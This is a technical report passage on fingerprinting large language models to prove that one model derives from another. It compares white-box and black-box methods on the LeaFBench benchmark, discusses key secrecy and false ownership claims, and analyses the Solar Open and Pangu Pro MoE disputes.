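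The total is 149 instances. There are only six base models because TinyLlama appears only in its chat version. These six and the seven instruction-tuned models serve as the protected models, and pairing each of the 13 with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. According to the published model list, at most 279 of these pairs share a lineage, which leaves at least 1,658 independent pairs.

The 84 instances in the last six rows of the table reuse the weights of the seven instruction-tuned models, so they are duplicates for a method that reads weights. When *SELF* reran HuRef on only the 65 instances with distinct weights, its detection rate at 1% false positives was 88.8%, down from 94.3% on the full set. HuRef missed about 15 related pairs on both sets, so the duplicates raised its score mainly by adding easy cases.

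The "distilled" instances are also easier than the name suggests, at least for methods that read weights, because each student started with the weights of one of the seven models. HuRef and the method of Yoon and colleagues, which compares standard deviations across layers, both had an AUC of 1.000 on them. LeaFBench does not test whether a method can recognise a teacher from its answers alone.

### Scores and running times

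Shao and colleagues ran eight methods at least five times each. They measured running time on four models from the Qwen2.5-7B lineage, using two consumer graphics cards.

| Method | Access | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Partial AUC | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | white-box | 0.994 | 0.943 | 0.971 | 50 |
| Standard deviations | white-box | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 44 |
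| REEF | white-box | 0.896 | 0.634 | 0.832 | 44 |
| Gradients, adapted from TensorGuard | white-box | 0.798 | 0.374 | 0.708 | 110 |
| LLMmap | black-box | 0.632 | 0.253 | 0.635 | 78 |
| Model Equality Testing | black-box | 0.654 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 75 |
| Average response vectors | black-box | 0.581 | 0.282 | 0.646 | 1,113 |
| TRAP | black-box | 0.712 | 0.227 | 0.625 | 10,999 |

The two methods that compare weights directly are among the fastest and most accurate. TRAP took about three hours because it has to search for its prompts, even though Shao and colleagues limited the search to 100 rounds. An owner could reuse the prompts on later suspect models, which would reduce the average time per model.

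The running times of black-box methods depend heavily on the setup. Model Equality Testing took 75 seconds in the earlier test, but in *Reading Between the Lines* it took longer than ZeroPrint, which needed 425 seconds. The number of queries may explain the difference between the two tests.

### Base models are harder to recognise

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training in answering requests. Black-box methods did much worse when the protected model was a base model. These are the average AUCs for the six lineages that include both kinds:

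| Method | Base model protected | Instruction-tuned model protected |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| TRAP | 0.59 | 0.84 |

LLMmap's AUC was 0.257 with the base version of Gemma-2-2B, so an independent model usually looked closer to Gemma than a derivative did. Shao and colleagues think the main reason is that base models give more random and varied responses, which leaves a weaker pattern to compare.

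The choice of prompt can reduce the problem. Base models often can't answer a question sensibly, but they can continue code. *Reading Between the Lines* therefore uses unfinished code for ZeroPrint and reports an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.698 for Wikipedia text to continue and 0.622 for questions from TruthfulQA. Collecting several responses to each prompt also helps. The AUC fell to 0.607 with one response per prompt instead of 20.

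But the benchmark's design also favours instruction-tuned models. Each one is compared with itself and with 12 instances that run its exact weights under other settings, so 91 of the 149 related pairs with an instruction-tuned protected model compare identical weights. A protected base model has only one such pair, the comparison with itself. The gap in the table partly reflects the difference between recognising the same model under a new prompt and recognising a real derivative.

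White-box methods do not have this problem. HuRef and the standard-deviation method ranked every related instance correctly for all 13 protected models except TinyLlama. *SELF* attributes most of its errors on the benchmark to dot-v2.7, a merge that contains very little of TinyLlama, and reports that HuRef and REEF missed it too. The standard-deviation method probably caught it, because its AUC on merged models was 1.000.

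### Which changes do most damage

Changing the weights hurts black-box methods more than changing the settings does. The AUCs for each technique, averaged over both kinds of protected model, were:

| Suspect | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | TRAP | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, default settings | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.757 | 0.991 |
| Further fine-tuning | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.619 | 0.843 |
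| Adapters | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.661 | 0.986 |
| Quantization | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.743 | 0.851 |
| Merging | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.670 | 0.936 |
| Distillation | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.843 |
| General system prompts | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.728 | |
| Role-playing prompts | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.762 | |
| Step-by-step prompts | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.750 | |
| Sampling settings | 0.679 | 0.728 | 0.757 | |
| Retrieved documents | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.697 | |

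Model Equality Testing did no better than chance on fine-tuned models. This is understandable, because it was designed to check whether two services run the same model, and a fine-tuned model is a different one. TRAP worked well on quantized models but not on fine-tuned ones, as in the MergePrint experiments.

Role-playing prompts and sampling settings made almost no difference compared with the first row. Retrieval lowered TRAP's AUC by 0.06, perhaps because the added documents interfere with its carefully chosen tokens. Each row covers only 7 to 21 suspects, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

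LeaFBench does not include pruning, but *SELF* tested it on Llama-2-7b. A version pruned to 1.3 billion weights had a distance of 23.25 from the original, just under the threshold of 24. The closest independent model in the comparison was at 34.5. Further training of the pruned model reduced the distance to 16.8, so later training does not always weaken a fingerprint. The threshold seems to favor the method slightly, though, because *SELF* chose 24 partly for its accuracy on LeaFBench itself.

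### Why a high AUC can mislead

The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It therefore gives weight to thresholds that no owner would use, such as one that flags half of all independent models. Partial AUC covers only the part of the curve with a false positive rate of up to 5%. If A is the area under that part, the usual formula is

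partial AUC = ½ · [1 + (A − 0.00125) / (0.05 − 0.00125)]

A perfect method has an A of 0.05 and scores 1. For random guessing, A is 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125 and the score is 0.5. Shao and colleagues don't give their formula, but this one fits their results. It converts HuRef's 0.971 into an average true positive rate of 94.3% over this range, which is also its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

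TRAP has a higher AUC than Model Equality Testing, 0.712 against 0.654, but it detects more derived models only at thresholds too loose to support an accusation. Its partial AUC, which covers the strict range, is lower, at 0.625 against 0.672. By the formula, TRAP detects an average of 27% of derived models over that range and Model Equality Testing detects 36%. At a false positive rate of exactly 1%, which allows about 16 of the 1,658 independent pairs to be wrongly flagged, Model Equality Testing finds about 99 of the 279 related pairs and TRAP finds 63.

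Strict thresholds are difficult partly because some of the independent models are very similar in everything but their weights. LeaFBench counts Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as separate lineages, and 90 of the independent pairs contain one model from each. A method that can't tell these two lineages apart will use up its 16 permitted errors on those pairs alone.

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is even less informative here. A tester who declared every pair independent would be right at least 85.6% of the time, more often than LLMmap (84.4%) or TRAP (82.0%).

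Comparing the two AUCs can also reveal odd results. With Llama-2-7b as the protected model, REEF had an AUC of 0.750 and a partial AUC of 0.872, which converts to a true positive rate of 75%. REEF would get both figures if it ranked 15 of the 20 Llama-2 instances above nearly every independent model and the other five below nearly all of them. Fine-tuning would normally lower scores more gradually, so the five may be failed measurements. If so, REEF's overall score on LeaFBench is too low.

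### Screening a thousand suspects

Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, 10 of which are derivatives. At a false positive rate of 1%, any method would wrongly flag about 10 of the 990 independent models. HuRef would also flag about 9 of the 10 derivatives, so roughly half of its flags would be correct. LLMmap would flag 2 or 3 of the derivatives, so about one in five of its flags would be correct.

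The owner would have to lower HuRef's false positive rate to about 0.1%, without losing any true positives, for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. LeaFBench is too small to confirm such a rate, since 0.1% of its independent pairs is fewer than two.

The result depends on how common derivatives are among the suspects. If the owner had narrowed the list to 100 models and half were derivatives, LLMmap would correctly flag 12 or 13 of them, and only about half of such lists would produce a false alarm. A flag would be good evidence that a model is a derivative, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that it isn't, because LLMmap would miss the other 37 or 38.

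### Why new methods score higher in their own papers

Black-box methods usually perform much better in the papers that introduce them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* reports that its method detected more than 81% of derived models for every base model tested, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. LLMmap identified the right model version 95% of the time in its developers' test, but its AUC on LeaFBench was 0.632.

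Sometimes the two tests measure different abilities. LLMmap's developers trained it to tell versions apart, whereas LeaFBench counts a fine-tuned copy as a match for its parent. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF both matched all 48 derivatives to the correct base family out of six. This is consistent with REEF's 63% on LeaFBench, because choosing the closest family requires no threshold. Even a suspect unrelated to all six families would have been assigned to one of them.

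The original tests also covered fewer kinds of changes. According to Shao and colleagues, LLMmap, Model Equality Testing and TRAP were not originally tested on base, merged or distilled models, and TRAP was not tested on fine-tuned models either. The figures from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* cover further training and quantization, but not merging or changes to the system prompt.

Results also depend on the choice of independent models. Zeng and colleagues reran older methods on 34 models and compared each suspect's documented parent with models from other families. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.779, LLMmap 0.703 and REEF 0.968, all higher than on LeaFBench. ZeroPrint, at 0.714, did not score higher than it had on LeaFBench. Of the 22 parent-and-child pairs in the test, 16 involved only instruction tuning or quantization, and the benchmark did not address models with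 several parents.

Some methods use more than the model's text output. Zeng and colleagues' own method needed the probabilities of four answer letters to achieve its perfect ranking. The prompt-injection method detected over 90% of derived models in a "gray-box" setting, where the tester gets more information than the text alone. For an owner testing a service like Composer 2, the text-only figures are the relevant ones.

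### What the black-box methods of 2026 change

Progress on LeaFBench has been modest. Han and colleagues raised the detection rate at 1% false positives to about 40% with SetPrint, so the owner in the screening example would find 4 of the 10 derivatives. They also tested LLM DNA with a classifier trained on labelled examples. LLM DNA had a higher AUC than SetPrint (0.806 against 0.776) but detected only 29% of derived models at the same false positive rate. TRAP and Model Equality Testing showed the same pattern.

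Stemma, the multiple-choice method of Zhang and colleagues, detected 87.8% at the same false positive rate, but on their own set of 56 models. Much of its power comes from keeping only questions that the protected model answers wrongly, with confidence and in every order of the options, and that an unrelated model seldom answers the same way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched its base model's answers on 32 of 40 random questions and 39 of 40 selected ones. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that base model on 21 of the random questions and 10 of the selected ones.

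This figure can't be compared directly with the LeaFBench scores because the models differ. But Stemma clearly outperformed four older black-box methods on the same 770 pairs, so it is probably a real improvement. If it detected as many derived models on LeaFBench, it would come close to HuRef's performance using only text from the suspect model, whereas HuRef needs the weights.

Part of the advantage may come from how Zhang and colleagues prepare for the test. They try several question formats on each model and keep the one that most reliably produces a readable answer. This avoids much of the mismatch between base models and chat models, but it requires extra queries and works only with a service that answers multiple-choice questions. Stemma did even better when only the deployment settings changed, detecting 93.5% at 1% false positives over 1,260 pairs. As on LeaFBench, detection was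 harder when the weights changed.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended this kind of testing to models that process images as well as text, using 154 instances of 19 designs. They found that fingerprints made for text models fail to distinguish systems built on the same language model. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both contain Qwen2. A match between them would be correct for the owner of Qwen2 but could mislead someone who wants to know whether one of them came from the other.

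Huang and colleagues also test for the kind of distillation that LeaFBench leaves out, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers without inheriting its weights. They check whether the suspected teacher assigns unusually high probabilities to the student's outputs, and use reference models to account for easy questions and shared training data. An owner with access to the teacher's probabilities could use this test to look for distillation even when comparing the models' weights reveals nothing.

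## Protecting the key and guarding against false claims

Most of the black-box results so far depend on the suspect model's operator not knowing which prompts the owner will send. An operator who had the list could train the model to answer those prompts differently or make the service refuse them. Secrecy protects the owner from this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the owner chose the prompts fairly, which leaves an innocent developer unprotected against a false claim.

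Most schemes are less secure than the word "key" suggests. A cryptographic key is a random number from a range too large for anyone to guess it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and anyone can calculate the odds of a lucky guess. Most fingerprint keys, however, are private test sets. TCF's 20 questions come from a public test, as do most of the questions in DuFFin's fixed key, and no formula gives the probability that an operator will happen to train on the same material.

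### From creation to retirement

The owner first has to choose the type of prompt. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, trained fingerprints into their models using both strings of ten random tokens and natural questions on rare topics. They then tested the models under seven awkward system prompts, such as an instruction to answer like a pirate. The probability of the expected answer stayed above 99% for random strings and averaged 82.8% for natural questions. But a service can reject random strings because they aren't readable text.

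Before any dispute, the owner should register the key in a form that others can check later, usually a commitment. To make one, the owner runs the prompts, the answers and a copy of the model through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string with a date. Nobody can recover the prompts from the string, but changing even a comma would produce a different string, so the owner can't substitute new prompts afterwards. The hashed file should also contain a long random number, so that nobody can discover the prompts by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

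Once testing starts, the operator can log every prompt, because each one passes through its servers. Some tests need many queries. Russinovich and colleagues calculated that an owner would need 270 trials for a 99% chance of getting two correct answers from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, using natural questions and under the worst system prompt. Since a single trial can produce two correct answers, a trial must be a pass through all ten questions, which makes 2,700 queries in total.

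In court, the owner has to show some of the evidence. *iSeal* points out that a claimant who presents even one prompt and its answer reveals them to the opponent, who can pass them on to anyone else running a copy of the model. The owner should therefore stop using a prompt once the other side has seen it and knows what it is for.

### Why owners need several batches

Suppose a derived model gives 70% of the expected answers, and the threshold is 40%. The owner sends 20 prompts and gets 14 matches. The operator finds these prompts in the log and trains the model to answer them differently, so they now give no matches. A fresh batch of 20 may still give about 14. Pooling the two batches would give 14 matches in 40, or 35%, which is below the threshold, so the owner should score each batch separately. A large gap between the old batch and the new one would also suggest tampering.

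Fresh batches of prompts help only if training a model to forget one prompt leaves the others intact. In Instructional Fingerprinting, several secret strings lead to the same answer, so training a model to suppress that answer for one string can affect the rest. iSeal simulated an opponent who had learned a single prompt-answer pair, and the success rates of Instructional Fingerprinting and an older method fell sharply within a few rounds of training. Scalable Fingerprinting plants up to 24,576 pairs with varied answers, which would supply 1,228 separate batches of 20.

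Having many batches also makes cheating easier. If each batch has an independent 5% chance of a false match, an owner who tries ten and reports only the best has a 40% chance of getting a false match. The owner should therefore register the order of the batches as well as their contents.

Keeping the key secret may not be enough. Shao and colleagues report in their survey that determined operators can defeat many black-box schemes with little loss of model quality.

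### How unrelated models can be made to match

In the toy scheme with ten multiple-choice questions, a dishonest owner could choose questions as easy as naming the capital of France. Every competent model would give the same ten answers, a risk Wu and colleagues point out. The distance would then be 0, and the verdict would always be "derived".

Registering the questions in advance doesn't prevent this kind of false claim. If the owner registers a question about the capital of France in January, a new model that a competitor trains in June will still answer it correctly. The timestamp shows when the owner chose the questions, but not whether those questions distinguish a copy from an independent model.

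Requiring wrong or unusual answers makes cheating harder, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that it was still possible with image classifiers. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six. One of the six uses slightly altered images that the protected model and its copies misclassify but independent models don't. A dishonest accuser ignores the second condition and looks for images that mislead as many separately trained models as possible. The accuser needs training data similar to the suspect model's, but no access to the model itself, and so can register the images before the suspect model exists.

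The results for that scheme, with 100 images per test and suspects that differed from the accuser's model in both design and training data, were:

| Suspect | Wrong labels matched | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 72.6% | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68.4% | 28.5% | 36.0% |

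The middle threshold is the average match rate of independent and copied models. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among copies that a judge would make for calibration. False claims exceeded the middle threshold for all six schemes on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues say that only one scheme resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but their figures show that a second, DAWN, also did in one setting, where the false claim's match rate was 69.3% and the threshold was 76%.

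The accuser's model did not have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat every middle threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy.

These are old results on small classifiers, but language-model fingerprints have the same weakness in principle. A dishonest owner using TCF, for example, could keep strengthening the prefixes until they also misled unrelated models. White-box access doesn't solve the problem if the claimant chooses the inputs. *SELF* reports that an accuser can pick tokens that raise HuRef's similarity score for two unrelated models.

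### Checks by a judge

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge run the accuser's test on several independent models as controls and reject the claim if they all match. This works only if a timestamp shows that the test predates the suspect model. Otherwise, the accuser could build a test that matches the suspect model but not the controls. An accuser who has to commit to a test beforehand must rely on tricks that work on models in general, which the controls should expose.

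For image classifiers, the judge could train the control models, since each took between 11 and 68 minutes. Training several large language models for one dispute would be impractical, so a judge would have to use published models, and a careful accuser could test a claim against the same models first. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser who can submit many claims could learn how the judge's private controls behave. They recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

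The judge could also create the test. For a fingerprint found in a finished model, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, because the owner only has to register the model beforehand. Kimi K2.5, for example, was already public with a known release date, so a judge could have generated fresh prompts from it without relying on Moonshot AI's choices. If the prompts had to be trained into the model, the judge would have to supply them before every release, including the many that never lead to a dispute.

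Innocent developers could try to protect themselves by training their models to resist misleading inputs. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer.

### FIT-Print and a target chosen in advance

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute false claims to untargeted comparison, which accepts any output as long as two models agree on it. They tested this with images so easy that independent models classified them correctly and with high confidence. With the ModelDiff method, the average distance between independent models on a dog-breed task fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 for real derivatives. The evidence is weaker for another method, Zest, where the average distance between independent models also fell, but to 0.114, still above the 0.095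 for derivatives.

FIT-Print instead requires the model's responses to match a target that the owner has registered. In the experiments, this target was a black-and-white logo of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 bits. The owner adjusts a set of test images until the protected model's responses, converted to bits, reproduce the logo, then registers the model, images and logo together. The verifier later counts how many bits from the suspect model's responses differ from the logo.

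The threshold τ is the largest share of wrong bits that satisfies

Σ C(k, d)·(1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ, for d from 0 to τk, rounded down

Here k is the number of bits and κ is the false positive rate that the verifier will accept. With 256 bits and a κ of one in a billion, τ is 0.316, which allows 80 wrong bits. A model that produced each bit at random would get about 128 wrong.

FIT-Print flagged all 48 copied or modified models and none of the 144 independent ones. Shao, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether an owner could cheat by including independent models in the search for test images, but those models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. An opponent who knew the target logo but not the images raised one version's error rate only from 0.047 to 0.149, so the owner may be able to publish the logo and keep only the images secret.

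But the one-in-a-billion figure holds only if an independent model's bits behave like fair coin tosses. In one version of the method, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong, rather than 50%, when the verifier could see only each model's top label. A model with that error rate would get 80 or fewer wrong about 3.5% of the time, even if the bits were independent. The formula also relies on the test images being random, whereas a dishonest owner would choose them carefully. Shao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that their method resists false claims.

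FIT-Print was also tested on the text models GPT-2 and BERT, where the error rates ranged from 0 to 0.188. Those figures come from protected models, so they don't show how an unrelated language model would score. *SELF* describes targeted fingerprints as harder to abuse than untargeted ones but still vulnerable. FIT-Print also needs a trusted registry, which does not yet exist. Its developers suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one.

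### Chain & Hash

With Chain & Hash, the owner chooses the questions but not the answers. The hash that assigns them covers the whole set of ten questions, Q, and the list of 256 possible answers, R, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, the owner calculates

Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R)

where ‖ means joining the texts together. The remainder after dividing Hᵢ by 256 gives the position of the answer in the list, and the owner trains the model to give that answer.

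Suppose there are only two questions and four answers, numbered 0 to 3. The hash for the first question is 1,374, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so its answer is number 2. If the owner then removes a comma from the second question, the hash for the first question changes too, because Q contains both. It might become 8,021, which leaves a remainder of 1 and assigns answer number 1. (Real hashes are much longer numbers.)

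A claimant therefore can't ask a competitor's model ten questions, write down the replies and present them as a key, because the chance that all ten would match the hash is at most (1/256)¹⁰. Anyone with the questions, the answer list and the hash function can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust the owner's record of the answers.

The two-match rule for a positive verdict is much looser, but it works well when the questions are chosen honestly. Based on their measurements, Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gives the right answer to any one question 0.1% of the time, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.0045%. Sun and colleagues rebuilt the scheme on three models and got between seven and nine matches in ten, compared with none before training.

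A dishonest claimant could exploit a rule that accepts two matches. It is easy to write questions that models reliably answer with a word from the list, such as "Sure", and any small edit to the set of questions produces ten new target answers. About one version in 1,500 would match a model's existing replies at least twice by chance, and a computer can hash that many versions almost instantly. A timestamp protects against this less than it seems to, because future models may also answer "Sure". Requiring eight matches would make a chance pass practically impossible, and a marked model that gives each answer 90% of the time would still pass 93% of the time. But the owner would miss models that had lost most of their matches through fine-tuning. A registry could instead add its own random number to the hash after receiving the questions, so that the claimant gets only one try per registration.

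Chain & Hash also can't show who trained the original model. Someone who copies a model can train a second fingerprint into the copy, and both parties could then show valid matches. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by looking at the earliest public version. If company P publishes a model, A fine-tunes it, and B fine-tunes A's version, both P and A may have fingerprints in B's model. P can show that it came first by finding its fingerprint in A's version.

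Because the hash makes every answer depend on all ten questions, a judge has to see the whole set to check even one answer. An owner who expects several disputes would have to train several separate sets into the model and reveal one at a time.

### iSeal's secret outside the model

iSeal assumes a stronger opponent, who can read and change the stolen model's weights, see every incoming prompt and alter the replies. The owner, in turn, relies on a judge and a registration authority, both of which have to be honest. Everything that the opponent can't be allowed to find stays outside the model:

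1. The authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which is 128 bits. It uses the key to set the weights of a small network called the encoder, and gives the encoder to the owner with a set of ordinary texts.
2. The owner runs the texts through the encoder and trains the language model to recover the original text from the encoded version. The training targets include redundant symbols, which help the judge to correct errors in the reply.
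3. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the authority's texts, sends it to the suspect model and measures how much the reply overlaps with the original. A score above the threshold α means that the suspect is a copy.
4. The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

The claimant chooses neither the key nor the texts, so the tricks described earlier are hard to use. The opponent learns one text and its encoded form but doesn't get the encoder.

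The researchers report a 100% success rate on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, including after fine-tuning and attempts to disrupt the test. Random strings and inputs encoded with the wrong key never triggered the fingerprint, even when the key was wrong in only one place. Adding the fingerprint lowered Mistral 7B's average score on a set of language tasks from 64% to 55%, while three other models lost between 1 and 3 points.

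iSeal's key is closer to a real cryptographic key than those of the other schemes, but the 128 bits don't describe the security of the whole system. The standard encoder is a two-layer linear network, and enough known inputs and outputs determine a linear function even if nobody ever finds the key. The paper's proof covers an opponent with a limited number of examples, which fits the plan of revealing one text per dispute. A leak from the authority would be much more damaging, since it holds both the key and the texts.

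### Secrecy, public checks and repeated use

No current black-box testing scheme keeps the key secret, lets the public check the result and allows unlimited reuse without creating another problem.

| Approach | What the opponent learns | Who can check the verdict | Use in another dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompts shown in court | the prompts shown | anyone who sees them | needs a fresh batch |
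| Chain & Hash | a whole set of ten questions | anyone | needs another set |
| iSeal | one text and its encoded form | the judge and the authority | new text, same key |
| Prompts created by the judge | the prompts, once disclosed | anyone, after disclosure | judge creates new prompts |
| Weight comparison without prompts | nothing secret | anyone with both models | unlimited |

A zero-knowledge proof can keep the key secret, but it doesn't by itself rule out a false claim. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, which lets an owner prove that a secret trigger reveals a watermark in a neural network without showing the trigger. The proof is about 128 bytes, and anyone can check it in under a second. But other people can't test a hidden trigger on unrelated models to see whether it matches them too. To rule out a false claim, the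 proof would also have to show how the owner chose the trigger, or the owner would have to let a trusted examiner test it.

*SELF* avoids secret prompts by using only the weights. Like GhostSpec, it calculates the singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ, but only for a model's first few layers. It also calculates the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ·W_K, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Like the singular values, these survive a copier's reordering and rescaling. The claimant has no inputs to manipulate, and the same test works any number of times. A judge would still need dated copies to work out which model came first.

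The examiner needs temporary access to the weights of both models. *SELF* treats this as necessary for forensic work, but a company that sells access to a private model has good reason to refuse. In a dispute over Composer 2, Cursor would have had to give its weights to an examiner, and Moonshot AI might first have needed black-box evidence to persuade a court to order this.

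## How fingerprint evidence fared in disputes over real models

Unlike Cursor, the accused developers in the four disputes below had published their models' weights, so the accusers could examine the weights directly and others could check their findings.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, accused the Korean company Upstage of making its model Solar Open 100B by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in a government programme to build national AI models, which required each team to train its model from scratch, starting from random weights.

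Ko's main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm is a step that rescales a layer's activations to keep training stable. It has one weight for each activation, or 4,096 per step in Solar Open.

Accounts differ on how high the similarity was. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives 96.8% "in certain sections", while *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI's own later correction, puts the original claim at 0.99. Both figures are cosine similarities of the same kind of weights. The correction found values from 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the layer, so the two figures probably describe different layers or averages.

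Either figure could easily come from unrelated models. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two unrelated vectors both have entries with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The product of two matching entries averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the square of an entry averages 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65. The cosine similarity is therefore about

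0.64 / 0.65 ≈ 0.985

Subtracting the mean from every entry reduces the average product to 0 and the average square to 0.01, so the similarity is about 0. With 4,096 entries, chance typically moves it by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in either direction. Without this subtraction, a standard deviation of 0.08 would give a similarity of 0.99, and one of 0.145 would give 0.968.

Sionic AI redid the comparison using the Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting the means. This time it included two control models: INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE.

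| Pair | Relation | Highest cosine similarity of any layer | Typical Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine similarity, GLM looked as close to Phi as to Solar Open. Fine-tuning had made very small changes to over 90% of INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm weights in the first three layers, so its correlation near 1 was not just the result of its developer freezing those weights.

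The correction also contains an error. Its table gives the matching layers of Solar Open and GLM an average cosine similarity of 0.9497 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, but its chart shows one layer at 0.99. With 47 layers, that one layer would make the standard deviation at least 0.006. The exact values need to be checked by rerunning the published scripts. The main finding is more reliable, since Upstage also reported that the patterns did not match when it used Pearson correlation.

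A correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar Open is independent. A copier who reordered the entries of the embeddings would have to reorder the LayerNorm weights in the same way, which would remove the correlation. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question and recommended HuRef and REEF, which use much more of the model.

#### Upstage's reply

Upstage held a public session on January 2. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online. Chief executive Kim Sung-hoon showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The loss curves in the logs started high and fell gradually, as expected for a model trained from random weights. This was better evidence than any similarity score because it concerned how the training began. But watching a presentation is less reliable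 than testing the checkpoints, and Upstage chose what to show.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model. That is about right, because two LayerNorm steps in each of 48 layers, with 4,096 weights per step, come to 393,216 of the model's 102.6 billion weights. But Kim also said that the other 99.9996% was completely different, which doesn't follow. Ko's LayerNorm comparison left those weights out, so it could not show whether they were similar or different.

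Kim also said that the two models' vocabularies shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This is evidence against a simple copy, though a developer can copy a model and then replace its tokenizer and retrain the embeddings.

The models did have similar designs, and Upstage was open about it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage stayed close to the "proven designs" of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in deciding how many experts to use. It also lists differences, such as Solar Open's lack of the ordinary dense layers at the start of GLM-4.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes Ko as saying that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit. Kim answered that developers such as Zhipu do not publish their training code,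 so Upstage could not have reused it. Upstage had taken some of the code for running the model from a public library, and it did correct the licence notice on that code.

Ko apologised on January 3 for going public before checking the analysis further. By then, the original report was no longer online. Upstage stayed in the programme and passed the programme's second evaluation in August 2026 (최, 2026, *LG AI·SKT·업스테이지, 정부 독자 AI 기반모델 2차 평가 통과…모티프는 탈락*).

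### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

The accusation against Huawei in July 2025 rested on a better measurement. Yoon and colleagues, who published their work through a GitHub account called HonestAGI, used their standard-deviation method to compare models and found a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, well above most other pairs they compared. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen's model, meaning it had converted the model into a mixture of experts and trained it further. They also pointed to similar patterns in the constants that both models add to their attention calculations.

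Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model. It said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips and followed the licences of any open-source code it used. Pangu's published code did contain copyright notices naming the Qwen team, but reusing code does not prove that the lab also reused the model's weights.

The technical rebuttal was posted as a reply on GitHub in the name of Pangu's developers. They had run the same method on other pairs and got 0.87 for Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies, and 0.84 for Baichuan2-13B and Pangu. If those figures are right, 0.927 is much less remarkable. The gap between 0.927 and 0.87 is only about 1.4 standard errors for models with 40 to 48 layers, even if we treat every layer as an independent observation, which understates the uncertainty.

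Someone claiming to work on Pangu then published an anonymous essay saying that colleagues had built models from competitors' weights. The essay made the accusation more plausible to many readers, but nobody could confirm who wrote it.

The method's near-perfect results on LeaFBench make the match with Qwen harder to dismiss. But the benchmark does not include upcycling, and because it covers only seven lineages, it may contain no unrelated pairs as similar as those in the GitHub reply.

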